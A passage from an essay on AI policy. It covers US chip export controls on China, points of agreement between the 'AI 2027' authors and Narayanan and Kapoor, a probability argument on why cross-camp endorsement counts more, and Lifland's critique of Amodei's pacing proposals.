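The easing of the controls in 2026 is equally hard to interpret. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes months of mutual de-escalation in which China suspended its own controls on rare earths. During those months, the United States began to allow sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's stronger chips. American officials might have done this because they thought the chips unimportant or because they needed the minerals. Bessent then reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from China. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought it was still many years behind. If he is right, China may be accepting worse chips now to avoid depending on American ones later. That would mean the controls are slowing China today but may slow it less in future.

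Whether the controls are wise is a different question, and the reactions of China and Nvidia provide little evidence about it. China would resist an effective control whether it prevented a catastrophe or provoked one. Someone could accept that the controls slow Chinese developers and still oppose them for pushing China to build a chip industry that nobody else can restrict, or for making an agreement on AI safety harder to reach. Someone else could support the controls even while thinking that they slow China only a little, on the grounds that a few months matter.

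### Critics who accept part of a programme

Two widely read accounts of the future of AI came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* described AI systems that automate AI research and soon far surpass people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did. Later that year, the two groups published eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

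The *AI 2027* group agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody has solved alignment, that today's AI should not control critical systems, and that secretly accelerating AI research would be dangerous. They also agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and allow independent audits. Their reasons differed. The *AI 2027* group thinks alignment is essential because it expects other ways of controlling AI to fail once systems are far more capable than people, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust those other ways more.

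The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. The arms controllers of the 1960s had such an agreement too. *Adler emergence of cooperation* (2008), a blog summary of Adler's article, quotes him describing two groups of experts. One blamed international conflict on clashing national interests and the other blamed the weapons themselves, but hardly anyone in either group rejected the other's recommendations.

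Agreement between opposing camps is stronger evidence that a measure will work than agreement within one camp, because it doesn't depend on the premise in dispute. Suppose an outsider gives each camp a 40% chance of being right about the future, with a 20% chance that both are wrong, and thinks a measure has an 80% chance of working if a camp that endorses it is right and a 30% chance otherwise. With one camp's endorsement, the measure has a 50% chance of working. A hundred more endorsements from that camp add nothing, since they all rely on the same picture of the future. An endorsement from the other camp raises the chance to 70%, because the measure is then likely to work whichever camp is right.

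That calculation assumes that the camps endorse the same measure and that they reached their reasons separately. Both assumptions are somewhat doubtful here. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after talking to both sides, and they revised it until everyone was satisfied, which favours wording that each side can interpret differently. "Auditing" could mean a yearly visit or a team that works in the building. Some participants had also already heard each other's arguments at a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

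People who disagree about the future can also make the same mistake about the present. Both groups expected AI to speed up AI research only moderately before systems could match top human experts at nearly everything. METR estimated a doubling of speed at Anthropic in November 2026, which may not count as moderate.

The list of agreed points also leaves out the most demanding proposals, such as a pause or a limit on the speed of development, which at least some of the *AI 2027* group now want. Two programmes tend to overlap on their least demanding parts, much as the treaties that require least attract the most signatures. Auditing was also a small concession for Kapoor, who had helped to build an index in 2023 that scored AI developers on their transparency.

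A year later, Lifland (2026), one of the *AI 2027* group, assessed Amodei's November proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland supported mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but rejected Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

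Like Calvert's keen adviser, Lifland was likely to endorse these measures anyway, so Lifland's criticisms are more informative than the endorsement. Lifland was unimpressed by Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining. In the group's model, the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait before using a new model for research would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would put it off by about two months.
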